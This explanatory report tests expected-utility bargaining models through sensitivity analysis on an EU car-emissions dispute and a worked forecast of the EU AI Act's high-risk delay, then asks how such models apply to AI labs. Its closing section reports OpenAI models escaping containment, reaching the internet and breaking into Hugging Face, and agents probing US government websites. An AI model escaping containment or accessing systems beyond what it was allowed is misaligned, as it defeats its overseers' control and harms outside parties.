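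## How far does a forecast move when an input is wrong?

Researchers could measure the models' accuracy on 162 European issues because they knew how each one ended. An analyst forecasting a live decision has no outcome to check against, and some of her experts' scores are probably wrong. She can still test whether the errors matter by changing the inputs and settings and seeing how far the forecast moves, which modellers call sensitivity analysis. The ten-country dispute over car emissions is small enough that much of this can be done by hand.

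### Changing one input at a time

Most modellers who run a sensitivity analysis change one factor at a time and hold the rest fixed, according to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022). Greece, for example, wants a delay of 7 years and has a salience of 70. If the expert had scored its salience at 60, Greece's weight would fall from 5.6 to 4.8. The countries at 4 and 7 years would then have a combined weight of 33.3, and the three at 10 years would still have 33.6. The weighted median would move 3 years, from 7 to 10, which is half the length of the scale. The weighted mean would rise only from 7.390 to 7.395.

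The median jumps because it always falls on a position that some country holds, and no country holds one between 7 and 10. With the original scores, the countries at 4 and 7 years outweighed those at 10 by 34.1 to 33.6, so losing just over half a unit of weight was enough to move the median from 7 to 10. The mean shifts gradually, and Greece's position is already close to it, so giving Greece a little less weight barely changes it.

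Most of the other countries could also move the median to 10 years if their salience changed. The table shows how much each country's salience would have to change to do this, with the other nine fixed.

| Country | Position (years) | Salience | Change that moves the median to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 80 | Fall of more than 3.1 points |
| Netherlands | 4 | 80 | Fall of more than 6.3 |
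| Denmark | 4 | 100 | Fall of more than 10 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 20 | Fall of more than 16.7 |
| Greece | 7 | 70 | Fall of more than 6.3 |
| Belgium | 7 | 40 | Fall of more than 6.3 |
| Ireland | 7 | 10 | None (a fall to 0 gives a tie) |
| UK | 10 | 90 | Rise of more than 3.1 |
| France | 10 | 60 | Rise of more than 3.1 |
| Italy | 10 | 60 | Rise of more than 3.1 |

Every salience here is a multiple of ten. If the experts rounded, each score could be off by up to 5 points, and for four of the countries an error that large is more than enough to change the result. An analyst therefore cannot determine from these data whether the weighted median is 7 or 10.

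The weighted median can jump a long way after a small change in one actor's influence unless the actors are spread fairly evenly along the scale. Wise and Efird claim that, unlike some other forecasts, it does not jump after small changes in the actors' strength, but their own example contradicts this. The three actors at the low end of their scale have a combined influence of 112, and the three at the high end have 111. If the influence of the actor at 0.25 falls from 74 to 72, the weighted median moves from 0.25 to 0.84.

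An analyst who changes one input at a time can still miss a jump in the forecast. If she lowers Greece's score to 65, the median stays at 7, and she may decide that the score doesn't matter. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which the modeller moves each input across its whole range. This would reveal the threshold, but not the effect of changing inputs together. Lowering either Greece to 65 or Belgium from 40 to 35 leaves the median at 7, but lowering both moves it to 10. *A seven-step guide to spatial, agent-based modelling of tumour evolution* (2023) describes this as the method's main shortcoming, since it often misses interactions between inputs.

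### Drawing all the inputs at random

To test the effect of several inputs being wrong at once, the analyst can run the model several thousand times, each time drawing every input at random from the experts' ranges. Bueno de Mesquita's 95 per cent intervals come from such runs.

Suppose that each salience in the car dispute could lie anywhere within 10 points of its score, with every value equally likely (Denmark, already at 100, ranges from 90 to 100). The weighted median is then 7 years in about 55 per cent of draws and 10 years in the rest. An interval of "7 to 10 years" would be misleading because a reader might take 8 or 9 as the most likely result, so the analyst should report the two values and how often each occurs. The weighted mean stays between about 7.2 and 7.6 years in 95 per cent of draws.

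These draws treat the experts' errors as unrelated, so they rarely produce either of the following two patterns. If an expert overrates how much every government cares, and all ten saliences should be a tenth lower, every weight shrinks in the same proportion and neither the median nor the mean moves. The simulated bargaining would still change, because salience is also the chance that a country resists a challenge. If the expert sympathises with the four countries at 4 years and has scored each of them 5 points too high, the corrected median is 10.

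Random draws show the analyst that the median could be 7 or 10, but not which score she should check.

### Finding which inputs matter together

Variance-based methods can be used to answer that question by dividing up the variance of the forecast, which measures how widely it spreads over the random draws. The best known are the Sobol indices, two of which are useful here.

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of one input. The total-effect index, which *SSRCA* (2025) applies to agent-based models, also counts the input's interactions with others:

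total effect = average variance left when every other input is fixed ÷ total variance

If the two indices are close, the input affects the forecast independently of the other inputs. If the total effect is much larger, the input matters mainly in combination with others. The table gives approximate values for the car dispute, using the same ranges as before.

| Salience of | Share of the mean's variance | Share of the median's variance, alone | Share of the median's variance, with interactions |
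|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 32% | 13% | 40% |
| UK, France or Italy (each) | 19% | 13% | 40% |
| Netherlands | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Greece or Belgium (each) | Under 1% | 3% | 20% |

(The last column adds up to more than 100 per cent because each interaction counts once for every input involved.)

Each input affects the mean almost independently of the others, and the analyst can ignore Greece's salience. For the median, knowing Greece's salience alone would tell her very little about whether the result is 7 or 10, but once she knows the other nine inputs, it often determines which.

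According to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), these methods need N × (d + 2) runs, where d is the number of inputs and N ranges from hundreds to thousands. For ten countries with three inputs each and an N of 1,000, that is 32,000 runs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) calls the computation required a major obstacle for large simulations, but a bargaining model with ten actors is far smaller.

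The Sobol method's assumptions are a bigger worry. *The Impact of Individual's Ecological Factors on the Dynamics of Alcohol Drinking* (2020) notes that the method treats inputs as independent, so biased experts cause the same problem for it as for separate random draws. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling* reports that one variance-based method, eFAST, wrongly attributed random noise to the inputs. This would not affect the original model, which has no random element. It could affect the KTAB model of Chinese energy reform, where an actor with several proposals picks one by a weighted random draw. An analyst using that model should run each set of inputs several times and average the results.

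### Settings that no expert supplies

The programmer sets some of the numbers in the original model, including Q, the probability that an unchallenged rival stays where it is. Bueno de Mesquita uses 0.5 when he has no independent measure of Q, but Scholz and colleagues used 1 to reproduce his published graphs. When they changed Q to 0.5 and redrew the dispute from the Netherlands' perspective, Greece and Belgium both moved to a different quadrant, which represents a different class of outcome for their contests with the Netherlands. They considered it undesirable for an arbitrary number to have so much effect.

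The first pass of the calculation, before the program works out which countries are cautious, suggests what happened. With Q at 1, the Netherlands expects to gain 0.11 by challenging Greece and 0.49 by challenging Belgium. With Q at 0.5, the formula subtracts the value of waiting to see whether the rival drifts to the median. If the program counts that drift as good for the Netherlands, waiting is worth 0.5 and the gains fall to −0.39 and −0.01, so the Netherlands no longer challenges either country. It would still challenge Ireland, the third country at 7 years, which is consistent with Scholz and colleagues naming only the other two.

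But Greece and Belgium already stand at the median, so a "drift" there changes nothing, and waiting should be worth nothing to the Netherlands. The 0.5 comes from the reconstruction's doubtful formula for the value of such a move. At least part of the sensitivity to Q may therefore be a flaw in the reconstruction that the firm's own program may not have.

The number of rounds is another setting. Scholz and colleagues ran the car dispute for eight rounds:

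| Round | Weighted median (years) | Weighted mean (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

An analyst who stopped once the median had stayed the same for four rounds would have forecast 9.9 years. In the next round, the sixth, the median fell to 7.4, which was 1.4 years below the 8.833 years the countries agreed on. The seventh round's forecast was almost exactly right. Nothing in the algorithm makes the results settle, so an analyst with no evidence about how long the talks will last should report the forecasts from every round. If she had run only the first four rounds here, she would have reported 8.4 and 9.9 and would not have known that the median could fall to 7.4.

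The mean hardly moves in eight rounds, which suggests that the simulated bargaining moved countries about equally in both directions. Scholz and colleagues were surprised that Bueno de Mesquita kept the median as his forecast, since his rules for compromise let countries settle on intermediate positions.

*A seven-step guide* recommends varying a model's mathematical relationships as well as its numbers. In the car dispute, one such relationship is how a country's satisfaction falls as the delay moves away from the one it wants. If satisfaction falls in proportion to the distance, the best-supported outcome is the weighted median, 7 years. If it falls with the square of the distance, the best-supported outcome is the weighted mean, 7.39 years. If each country cares only about getting exactly the delay it wants, the best-supported outcome is 10 years, the position with the most weight behind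 it.

### What an interval leaves out

Random draws allow for errors in the experts' scores but not in the model, because every run uses the same rules and shares any mistakes in them. In the car dispute, the weighted mean stayed between 7.2 and 7.6 years in 95 per cent of draws, but the real outcome was 8.833 years, more than a year above the top of that range. The range is narrow because errors in the ten scores mostly cancel out when averaged, which would happen even if averaging were the wrong way to forecast this dispute.

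A 2011 dispute over Bueno de Mesquita's work was mainly about the first kind of error. In *Real time, time series forecasting of inter- and intra-state political conflict*, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt proposed a statistical method that attaches uncertainty to its forecasts and applied it to violence between Israelis and Palestinians. They criticised Bueno de Mesquita's models for ignoring the experts' uncertainty about influence, salience and resolve, and for leaving out random elements in what actors want.

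Bueno de Mesquita replied in the same journal issue that he had been dealing with uncertain inputs for more than ten years, citing published examples from 1998 and 2009. That July, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011) still wrote in *Racing Horses* that by all indications he made no effort to gauge his experts' uncertainty, and that he did not report using any systematic method for questioning them.

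Bueno de Mesquita is right that the model can handle uncertain inputs. Any analyst can run it many times with different numbers, and he evidently has. The critics have a stronger case when they ask where the ranges come from. If the experts did not state how unsure they were, the width of the interval reflects the analyst's guess about their uncertainty. Bueno de Mesquita also did not answer the point about random elements in what actors want, since each run is still deterministic when the inputs vary.

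Neither side's argument shows whether the intervals are reliable. Brandt and colleagues describe the usual test, which is to count how often the real outcome falls inside the interval. A 95 per cent interval should contain about 19 outcomes in 20. Bueno de Mesquita could have run this test on the 162 European issues, but his article reports only the size of the forecast errors. The test would also have detected faults in the model's rules, because intervals that allow only for bad inputs will miss too often if the rules are wrong.

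Errors in the scores can also affect which model looks best. Slapin (2014), in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to measurement error in the European data when using it to choose between theories. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, agreed that the error mattered but replied that an unrealistic assumption had produced his results. They still found that bargaining models predicted better than models built on the EU's formal procedures. Both sides had to assume the size and form of the errors, as an analyst does when she sets a range.

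### Whom to research, and whose change of mind matters

The score most worth checking is one that is both uncertain and able to change the forecast. In the car dispute, a one-point change in Germany's salience has twice the effect of a one-point change in Belgium's. But suppose the experts agree on Germany's salience to within 2 points and can say only that Belgium's is between 20 and 60. No value in Germany's range changes the median on its own. The median becomes 10 whenever Belgium's salience is below 33.75, which is about a third of its range, so the analyst should use her next interview to ask about Belgium.

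Positions need the same check. Junge and Koenig (2007) traced errors in models of EU lawmaking and concluded that researchers should specify the actors' preferences more accurately. Suppose an expert suspects Italy would really argue for 7 years. With Italy at 7, the countries at 4 and 7 outweigh those at 10 by 43.7 to 24.0. The saliences in the earlier table then no longer matter, so asking about Italy's position would be more informative than asking about salience.

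The analyst moves each actor along the scale in turn, keeping its other scores fixed, to see whose change of mind would alter the outcome. If France switched from 10 years to 4, the weighted median would fall from 7 to 4 and the mean from 7.4 to 6.5. If the UK moved only as far as 7, the median would stay at 7. A campaigner who wanted early emission standards would therefore do better to persuade France to accept 4 years than to persuade the UK to accept 7.

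Ireland has the smallest weight of the ten, yet if it moved from 7 to 10, the median would move with it, while the mean would rise by only 0.02. When almost any actor can flip the median, the two sides are close to a tie, so the analyst should give both outcomes rather than conclude that Ireland controls European car policy. If moving France changes both the median and the mean, the result more likely reflects France's real importance.

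These sums cover only the opening vote. To test a forecast that includes the bargaining, the analyst has to rerun the whole simulation after each change, as the KTAB study did when it moved Xi Jinping's position across the scale. She should also repeat these runs with Q set to 0.5 and to 1, and with different numbers of rounds. If France matters under only one of those settings, its importance may come from how the program is set up.

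## How would one model a real AI rule, the delay of the EU's high-risk duties?

A second search, in October 2026, again found no published work that used the original model, the 2011 model, KTAB or an exchange model to forecast an AI decision. Consultants may have made such forecasts for private clients.

The closest existing work is a pilot in *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis. Simulated stakeholders report their stance on an AI measure, from −2 to +2, and how much AI matters to them. A simulated government weights the stakeholders by electoral power and estimates the probability that it will adopt the measure. These inputs resemble position, salience and influence, but the stakeholders don't try to change one another's stances, and the result is a probability rather than a point on a scale.

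*GPS-Bench* also tests a simpler rule, that governments adopt measures the public cares about and industry can accept at low cost. Of eleven real measures, three fit that description, and governments adopted all three. Four of the five that experts favoured despite high costs and little public interest failed. Eleven cases is a small sample, and anyone rating a past measure's cost to industry probably knows whether it passed, which could bias the ratings.

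Other work on AI policy is further from this method. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), language-model agents negotiate a budget on behalf of invented people, and agents told to send long messages have more influence on the result. An expert on ministries could not score that kind of influence, because it arises in a chat between programs. *The Criteria of Chinese Regulatory Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) simulates three types of actor (regulators, independent institutions and AI companies) rather than named ones. A working paper on the race to artificial general intelligence, announced by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), was co-written by a different Bueno de Mesquita, Ethan, and models competition between firms without expert scores.

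A worked example therefore has to start from the documents of a real decision. The European Union's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI is suitable because the main dispute can be expressed as a number of months and many of the actors put their positions in writing.

### The decision and its scale

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in 2024, but its duties start in stages. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, had another year. By late 2025, the technical standards that companies would follow to show compliance were behind schedule, and some governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

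On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a delay. The Council, where the 27 national governments sit, and the European Parliament both had to approve it. The issue scale is the number of months by which the first date, 2 August 2026, moves. Keeping that date is 0, and moving it to 2 December 2027, the latest date the Commission proposed for it, is 16.

Denmark asked governments for their positions on almost exactly this scale while it chaired the Council. In a discussion paper circulated before a meeting on 15 December, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), it invited each government to choose between the proposed length, a longer delay ("if so, how long?") and a shorter one ("if so, how short?"). The same wording would work well in an interview. The replies record what governments told one another in the negotiation rather than what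 ministers said to the press. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), Bulgaria accepted the proposed length and asked for governments to have more say in judging whether the standards were adequate.

### Who wanted how many months?

The Commission's position is the hardest to place because it proposed a floating date. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay would be 16 months if the Commission confirmed this in June 2027, but only 10 if it did so in early December 2026. The table below assumes the later date and puts the Commission at 16 months.

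The same assumption puts the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA at 22, because they asked for the rules to start a year after the standards were in place, six months later than the Commission proposed. It also puts SMEunited, which represents small businesses, with the Commission, because SMEunited wanted the start tied to the standards but didn't name a period. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, is easier to place because it asked for a fixed date of 2 December 2027.

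The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the governments' written comments, which were due on 26 February 2026. By then Cyprus was chairing the Council, and its compromise text had replaced the floating date with a fixed 2 December 2027. Sweden, Denmark and Hungary supported that, and Italy kept the date in its own redraft. Germany preferred 12 months for both groups of systems, though it called its views preliminary. Austria wanted the duties to start as planned and only the penalties to be delayed. Ireland and Estonia asked for fixed dates without arguing for a particular length of delay.

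The Parliament has one entry in the table because its committee vote was so lopsided that separate entries for the political groups would add little. The two responsible committees backed the fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, on a report led by one member from the centre-right European People's Party and one from the liberal Renew group. The full Parliament took the same position in late March, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026).

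On the other side, the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, regretted it. When the proposal came out, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch said that consumers would bear the consequences (Euronews, 2025). Placing these groups at 0 assumes that they wanted the original date, which seems a fair reading of their objections.

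The influence and salience scores below are invented for illustration, not elicited from experts. The Parliament gets 100 for influence, and the governments share another 100, because both institutions must approve the law. The governments' shares roughly follow population, with some extra for Germany.

| Actor | Position (months) | Date of position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
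| Parliament | 16 | March 2026 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Commission | 16 | November 2025 | 60 | 80 | 48 |
| Germany | 12 | February 2026 | 25 | 80 | 20 |
| Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Italy, Sweden | 16 | December 2025 to February 2026 | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| Austria | 0 | February 2026 | 5 | 60 | 3 |
| The other 20 governments | 16 (assumed) | February 2026 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| CCIA Europe | 16 | By March 2026 | 20 | 80 | 16 |
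| SMEunited | 16 | By March 2026 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Connect Europe and GSMA | 22 | By March 2026 | 15 | 40 | 6 |
| Consumer and rights groups | 0 | By March 2026 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

The positions in the table do not all date from the same time. The documents last show governments disagreeing about when the high-risk duties should start in the February comments. On 13 March the governments agreed a joint position with a fixed date of 2 December 2027. A table of positions from April, just before the final talks, would have put both institutions at 16, leaving nothing to forecast about this date.

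### The two quick forecasts and one challenge

The total weight is 211. The weighted mean is 14.8 months, which would put the start date in late October 2027. The weighted median is 16 months, because only 33 units of weight lie below that point and 6 above it.

The Parliament and Germany, which are 4 months apart on a 22-month scale, show how the simulated bargaining would work. The calculation uses the original model's formulas and assumes that every actor is risk-neutral and that rivals stay where they are if unchallenged. Only the actors at 0 or 12 months support Germany, so its probability of winning is 33 ÷ 211, or 0.16.

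Germany's expected utility from challenging the Parliament is −0.07, and the Parliament's from challenging Germany is +0.27. In the model, this leads to a compromise in which Germany concedes 4 × 0.07 ÷ 0.27, or about one month, and moves from 12 months to 13.

The Parliament also expects to gain by challenging every other actor that is not at 16, and none of them expects to gain by challenging the Parliament. The first round therefore mostly pulls the outliers towards 16, which is already the weighted median, so the simulation adds nothing to that forecast.

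Low salience distorts one of the other pairs, as it did for Luxembourg and Ireland in the car-emissions dispute. The consumer and rights groups would have only a 6 per cent chance of winning a contest with the 20 other governments, yet they expect to gain 0.37 by challenging them, because the governments' salience is only 40. In practice, a busy government that has settled its position in the Council doesn't usually drop it because a consumer group asks. The governments still prevail, because they expect to gain more by challenging the groups. An analyst might raise the governments' salience to remove this distortion, but then she would be choosing an input for its effect on the result.

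### Two doubtful inputs

The first uncertainty is when the standards would be ready. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), the full set was not expected before late 2026. If the Commission had confirmed them on 2 December 2026, its proposal would have delayed the rules by 10 months. That date would move the Commission and SMEunited from 16 months to 10, and the telecoms associations from 22 to 16. Drawing each position at random separately would rarely produce all three changes together.

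The second doubt is about the 20 other governments. The table lists them at 16 months because Cyprus, the chair, put that date in its text after two months of consultation, and a chair who wants a deal is unlikely to choose a date that most governments dislike. Some of the 20 may still have leaned towards Germany's 12 months.

| Inputs | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 14.8 | 16 |
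| Standards ready in December 2026 | 13.1 | 16 |
| The 20 other governments at 12 | 14.4 | 16 |
| Both changes | 12.7 | 12 |

Neither change alone moves the median from 16 months. Together they put 107 units of weight at 12 months or below and 104 at 16, so the median falls to 12 months and the mean falls by about two. Here too, an analyst who tested one input at a time would have reported a stable median of 16 months.

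A few telephone calls in February, to the bodies writing the standards and a handful of the larger delegations, could have settled both doubts. Scoring everyone's influence more carefully would have been a worse use of time, because 172 of the 211 units of weight in the first table are at 16 months, so almost any plausible influence and salience scores give the same median.

### The outcome, and why this is not a test

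The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after a session that lasted nine hours, according to Mondaq. The Parliament approved it on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products on 2 August 2028.

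The delay to the first date was therefore 16 months. The weighted median was exactly right, and the weighted mean was 1.2 months too low.

This is not evidence that the model works, because the outcome was known before anyone chose the scores. The 20 silent governments were given a score of 16 partly because the Council ended up there. The forecast was also easy, since someone who predicted in November 2025 that the last date in the Commission's proposal would become law would have been right too. As the talks were starting, A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* described the fixed dates as likely to survive them.

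The median's win over the mean is also weak evidence, because it is a single case and Achen found the weighted mean hard to beat across many EU decisions. The mean did worse here for a reason that may apply to other start dates. When a draft already contains a specific date, lawmakers tend to accept it or replace it with another specific date, and they seldom settle on a date in between, such as the end of October.

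A fair back-test would take the governments' positions from their December 2025 replies, written before the Cypriot compromise brought them closer together. Influence and salience would be harder to score fairly, because any expert scoring them now knows who prevailed.

### The first draft

The model treats the Commission as one more actor, with a weight of 48, but only the Commission could propose the first date, and most of the other actors then took a position on that date. Five governments, CCIA Europe and the Parliament's committees all settled on 2 December 2027, which had no special meaning before the Commission proposed it. If the Commission had proposed 2 August 2027, many of them might have supported a 12-month delay instead. If so, their positions are partly an effect of the Commission's choice, yet the model counts them as independent support for it.

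Writing the first draft gave the Commission only limited power over the outcome. It wanted a floating date, and by 15 December its officials were explaining to governments why they had not simply moved the dates, according to the slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The governments and the Parliament replaced the floating date with fixed dates anyway. Both also restored a duty to register certain systems, which the Commission had proposed to drop. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* described governments in February moving the text further and further from the Commission's version.

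The Commission got the length of delay it proposed, but not the mechanism. An agenda-setting model, like the one that best explained the euro-crisis reforms, would represent this outcome better than a table of weights.

### What would have happened without a deal

If the talks had failed, the old date of 2 August 2026 would have stood, so the reversion point on this scale is 0. A&O Shearman advised companies to keep preparing for that date until the change became law. The original model does not include a reversion point, but it matters a great deal to the bargaining.

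Germany, the clearest example, wanted a delay of 12 months. A 16-month delay was only 4 months from that position, while no deal meant no delay at all, which was 12 months from it. Blocking the law over the length of the delay would have hurt Germany more than accepting 16 months, and the other governments could work that out. The 13-month compromise in the simulated challenge therefore gives Germany more on this question than it could have won by threatening to block the law.

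With this reversion point, the Nash bargaining solution also gives the wrong prediction if it includes Austria and the consumer groups. Both are at 0 and lose from any delay, so the solution would predict that the old date stays. Neither had a veto, so the analyst must either leave out actors who cannot block a decision or assume that they got something elsewhere in the package.

Failure to reach a deal would also have been worse than "0 months" suggests. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, called the delay inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet. Without a deal, the duties would have applied even though companies had no finished standards for them and some countries had no authority to enforce them. The line has no point for a rule that is in force but that nobody can follow. Austria's proposal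 to apply the duties on time and the penalties later comes close to this, so scoring it as 0 leaves out most of what Austria asked for.

### What else was in the package

Mondaq reports that the talks broke down on 28 April over AI in products with their own safety laws, and that the Council and the Parliament had already broadly agreed on the dates in March. A group of governments led by Germany wanted makers of machinery, medical devices, lifts and toys to follow only their sector's safety law, instead of both that law and the AI Act. The deal in May granted this only for machinery.

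An analyst who modelled only the dates would therefore have correctly forecast a delay of 16 months, but would have had no warning that the deal might collapse, leaving no delay at all. Her forecast held only if the rest of the package was settled, and she would have needed a second estimate for the chance of that.

The two dates were also linked. Germany asked for a 12-month delay for both groups of systems, and the final law delays the second date by that much, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Much of German industry makes machinery and other regulated products, so the second date may have mattered more to Germany than the first. If so, Germany's salience of 80 on the first date is too high. The accounts of the talks do not describe anyone trading months of delay for something else, but an exchange model would still be worth running on the whole package.

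The deadline for marking AI-generated content would have been a better question to forecast, since the Council and the Parliament still disagreed about it when the final talks began. The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six more months after 2 August 2026, and the Council kept that. The Parliament wanted three months, according to Niestadt.

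In February, Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria had opposed any extension. Poland called the issue its first priority and a key red line, but said it could consider a three-month extension with penalties delayed for six months. CCIA Europe asked for twelve months. Germany wanted to keep the six months, with a full year for systems used only in industry.

The final date was 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* describes this as a three-month delay, but it is four months after 2 August. The midpoint between the Council's six months and the Parliament's three is 4.5, so a simple average of the two positions came close. A weighted median could only have picked one of them. This comparison was also made after the event, and it shows that two deadlines in the same law can turn out very differently.

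### Which other AI rules fit on a line?

Start dates fit best, because delay runs along a single scale that everyone measures in the same unit. The same package had a third deadline, for the sandboxes in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Bulgaria wanted one more year, and Hungary and Italy wanted 16 months. The law gives national authorities until 2 August 2027, one year after the original date. US state legislatures also choose when AI laws take effect, and an analyst could similarly place a governor, a technology lobby and a consumer coalition on a scale of months.

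Maximum fines also fit on a scale, with some care. EU fines are usually capped at a percentage of worldwide turnover or a sum in euros, whichever is higher. In its February comments the Netherlands wanted the Commission to be able to fine some providers up to 7 per cent or €35 million for banned uses of AI, matching what national authorities can impose. For a large company only the percentage matters, so one scale of percentages is enough. For a small company the fixed sum may matter more, and a small-business lobby might have a firm position on that sum but none on the percentage.

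Size thresholds, a third group, decide which companies a law covers by staff, revenue or the computing power used to train a model. The Decoder reports that the new EU law eases some duties for companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. The choice of scale matters when positions differ by a factor of ten. Suppose two actors have equal weight, and one wants a law to cover models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations while the other wants 10^26. The mean is 5.5 × 10^25 on an ordinary scale, but about 3.2 × 10^25 on a scale that counts multiples of ten, which is closer to how people think about computing power. The median is the same on both scales because the actors stay in the same order.

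Whether providers must register a system that they have judged not to be high-risk can be treated as a yes-or-no question. An analyst can code the answers as 0 and 100, and the median then falls on the side with more weight. In the EU, the Commission wanted to drop the duty, but the Council and the Parliament brought it back in a simpler form. A scale with a few described steps, from no registration to a full entry, would have allowed for that result if the analyst had thought of the middle step in advance.

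The remaining disputes in the package fit much less well:

- **Which products leave the AI Act.** The number of sectors could go on a line, but a government that wants medical devices out will not accept lifts instead. The deal took out machinery, and a forecast of "one sector" would not have said which.
- **What a ban covers.** The Council and the Parliament agreed early to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, and a note from the Council of the EU (2026) in April shows the two sides wanting the ban framed narrowly. The dispute was then about wording. Mondaq's *Provisional Agreement Reached On AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) mentions a reported debate over whether it reaches bikini photos, which the Commission's guidelines may have to settle.
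- **Who enforces the rules.** The EU's AI Office will supervise some systems, and national authorities keep others, including those used in law enforcement, border control, courts and financial institutions. Each exception has its own supporters, and a single score for "more central" would hide them.

KTAB's multi-issue version could treat such a list as a set of yes-or-no questions, but many of the scores it needs would be for actors who have no view on most of the sectors.

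Placing actors on a line also works better for forecasting what a law will say than whether it will pass. In the EU case nearly everyone wanted some delay, so it was reasonable to assume that a law would pass. A state bill on AI may die in committee or be vetoed by the governor, so the analyst also needs the probability of passage, which a table of positions on the start date does not contain.

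## Can the model forecast what AI labs and the organisations that use AI will do?

The delay of the EU's duties for high-risk AI was a legislative bargain, similar to the cases on which researchers have tested these models. Decisions by labs and buyers of AI are less like those cases. Bueno de Mesquita designed his models for negotiations where coercion is possible, such as a merger between two firms, not for open markets or long relationships in which the same parties trade favours.

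A lab's decision about whether to release a model mostly meets these conditions, because a few people make it and others can threaten to resign, withhold money or regulate. The spread of AI through thousands of companies does not meet them. Relations between the labs are harder to classify. The same few companies respond to one another's moves year after year, but there is little sign that they trade concessions across issues.

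### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Of the well-documented lab decisions, the dispute that followed is probably the closest to the bargaining these models describe. The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

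An analyst who based the influence scores on OpenAI's legal documents would instead have forecast that Altman would stay out. The table uses invented scores on a scale from 0 (Altman stays out) to 100 (he returns), with every salience set to 100.

| Actor | Position | Influence, from legal powers | Influence, from what each could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors who dismissed him | 0 | 100 | 50 |
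| Microsoft | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Employees | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Other investors | 100 | 0 | 30 |

The weighted median and mean are both 0 with the legal scores, and 100 and 80 respectively with the other set. The scores in the last column benefit from hindsight. Still, an expert applying the model's definition of influence on 18 November would have had to consider what would happen to OpenAI if its staff left. The error comes from using formal power as a shortcut for influence, as was done with Council votes in the car-emissions data.

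Estimates of salience would also have been wrong, because few engineers would put work aside for a question about the board on an ordinary day, but nearly all of them did that weekend.

An analyst listing the players on 16 November might have left out the employees and Microsoft, since only the directors had a vote. Bueno de Mesquita wrote in 2011 that he was still developing a version in which players enter and leave during the game. In the published version, the analyst has to list every player at the start.

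### The 2026 training pauses

Israel National News reported in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* that two OpenAI models escaped containment in July 2026, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

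The people with a stake were Altman, the researchers whose training runs would stop, the safety staff, investors, customers waiting for new models, and US officials. In June, an outsider could have listed most of them and guessed that few wanted a pause. But the method forecasts only decisions that somebody has already thought of. The outsider would have had no reason to draw the issue scale, because hardly anyone was then asking how many weeks OpenAI would stop training after its own models broke into another company.

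On a Friday in late September, OpenAI disclosed that it was investigating incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. It paused training of its newest models a few hours later, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian wire report. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week later, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*.

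The accounts differ on the date of the incident that led to the pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) links the pause to a model that used a faulty setting to reach the internet on 20 September. EdexLive gives the same cause but dates it 2 September. If the later date is correct, OpenAI's managers changed their minds within about five days.

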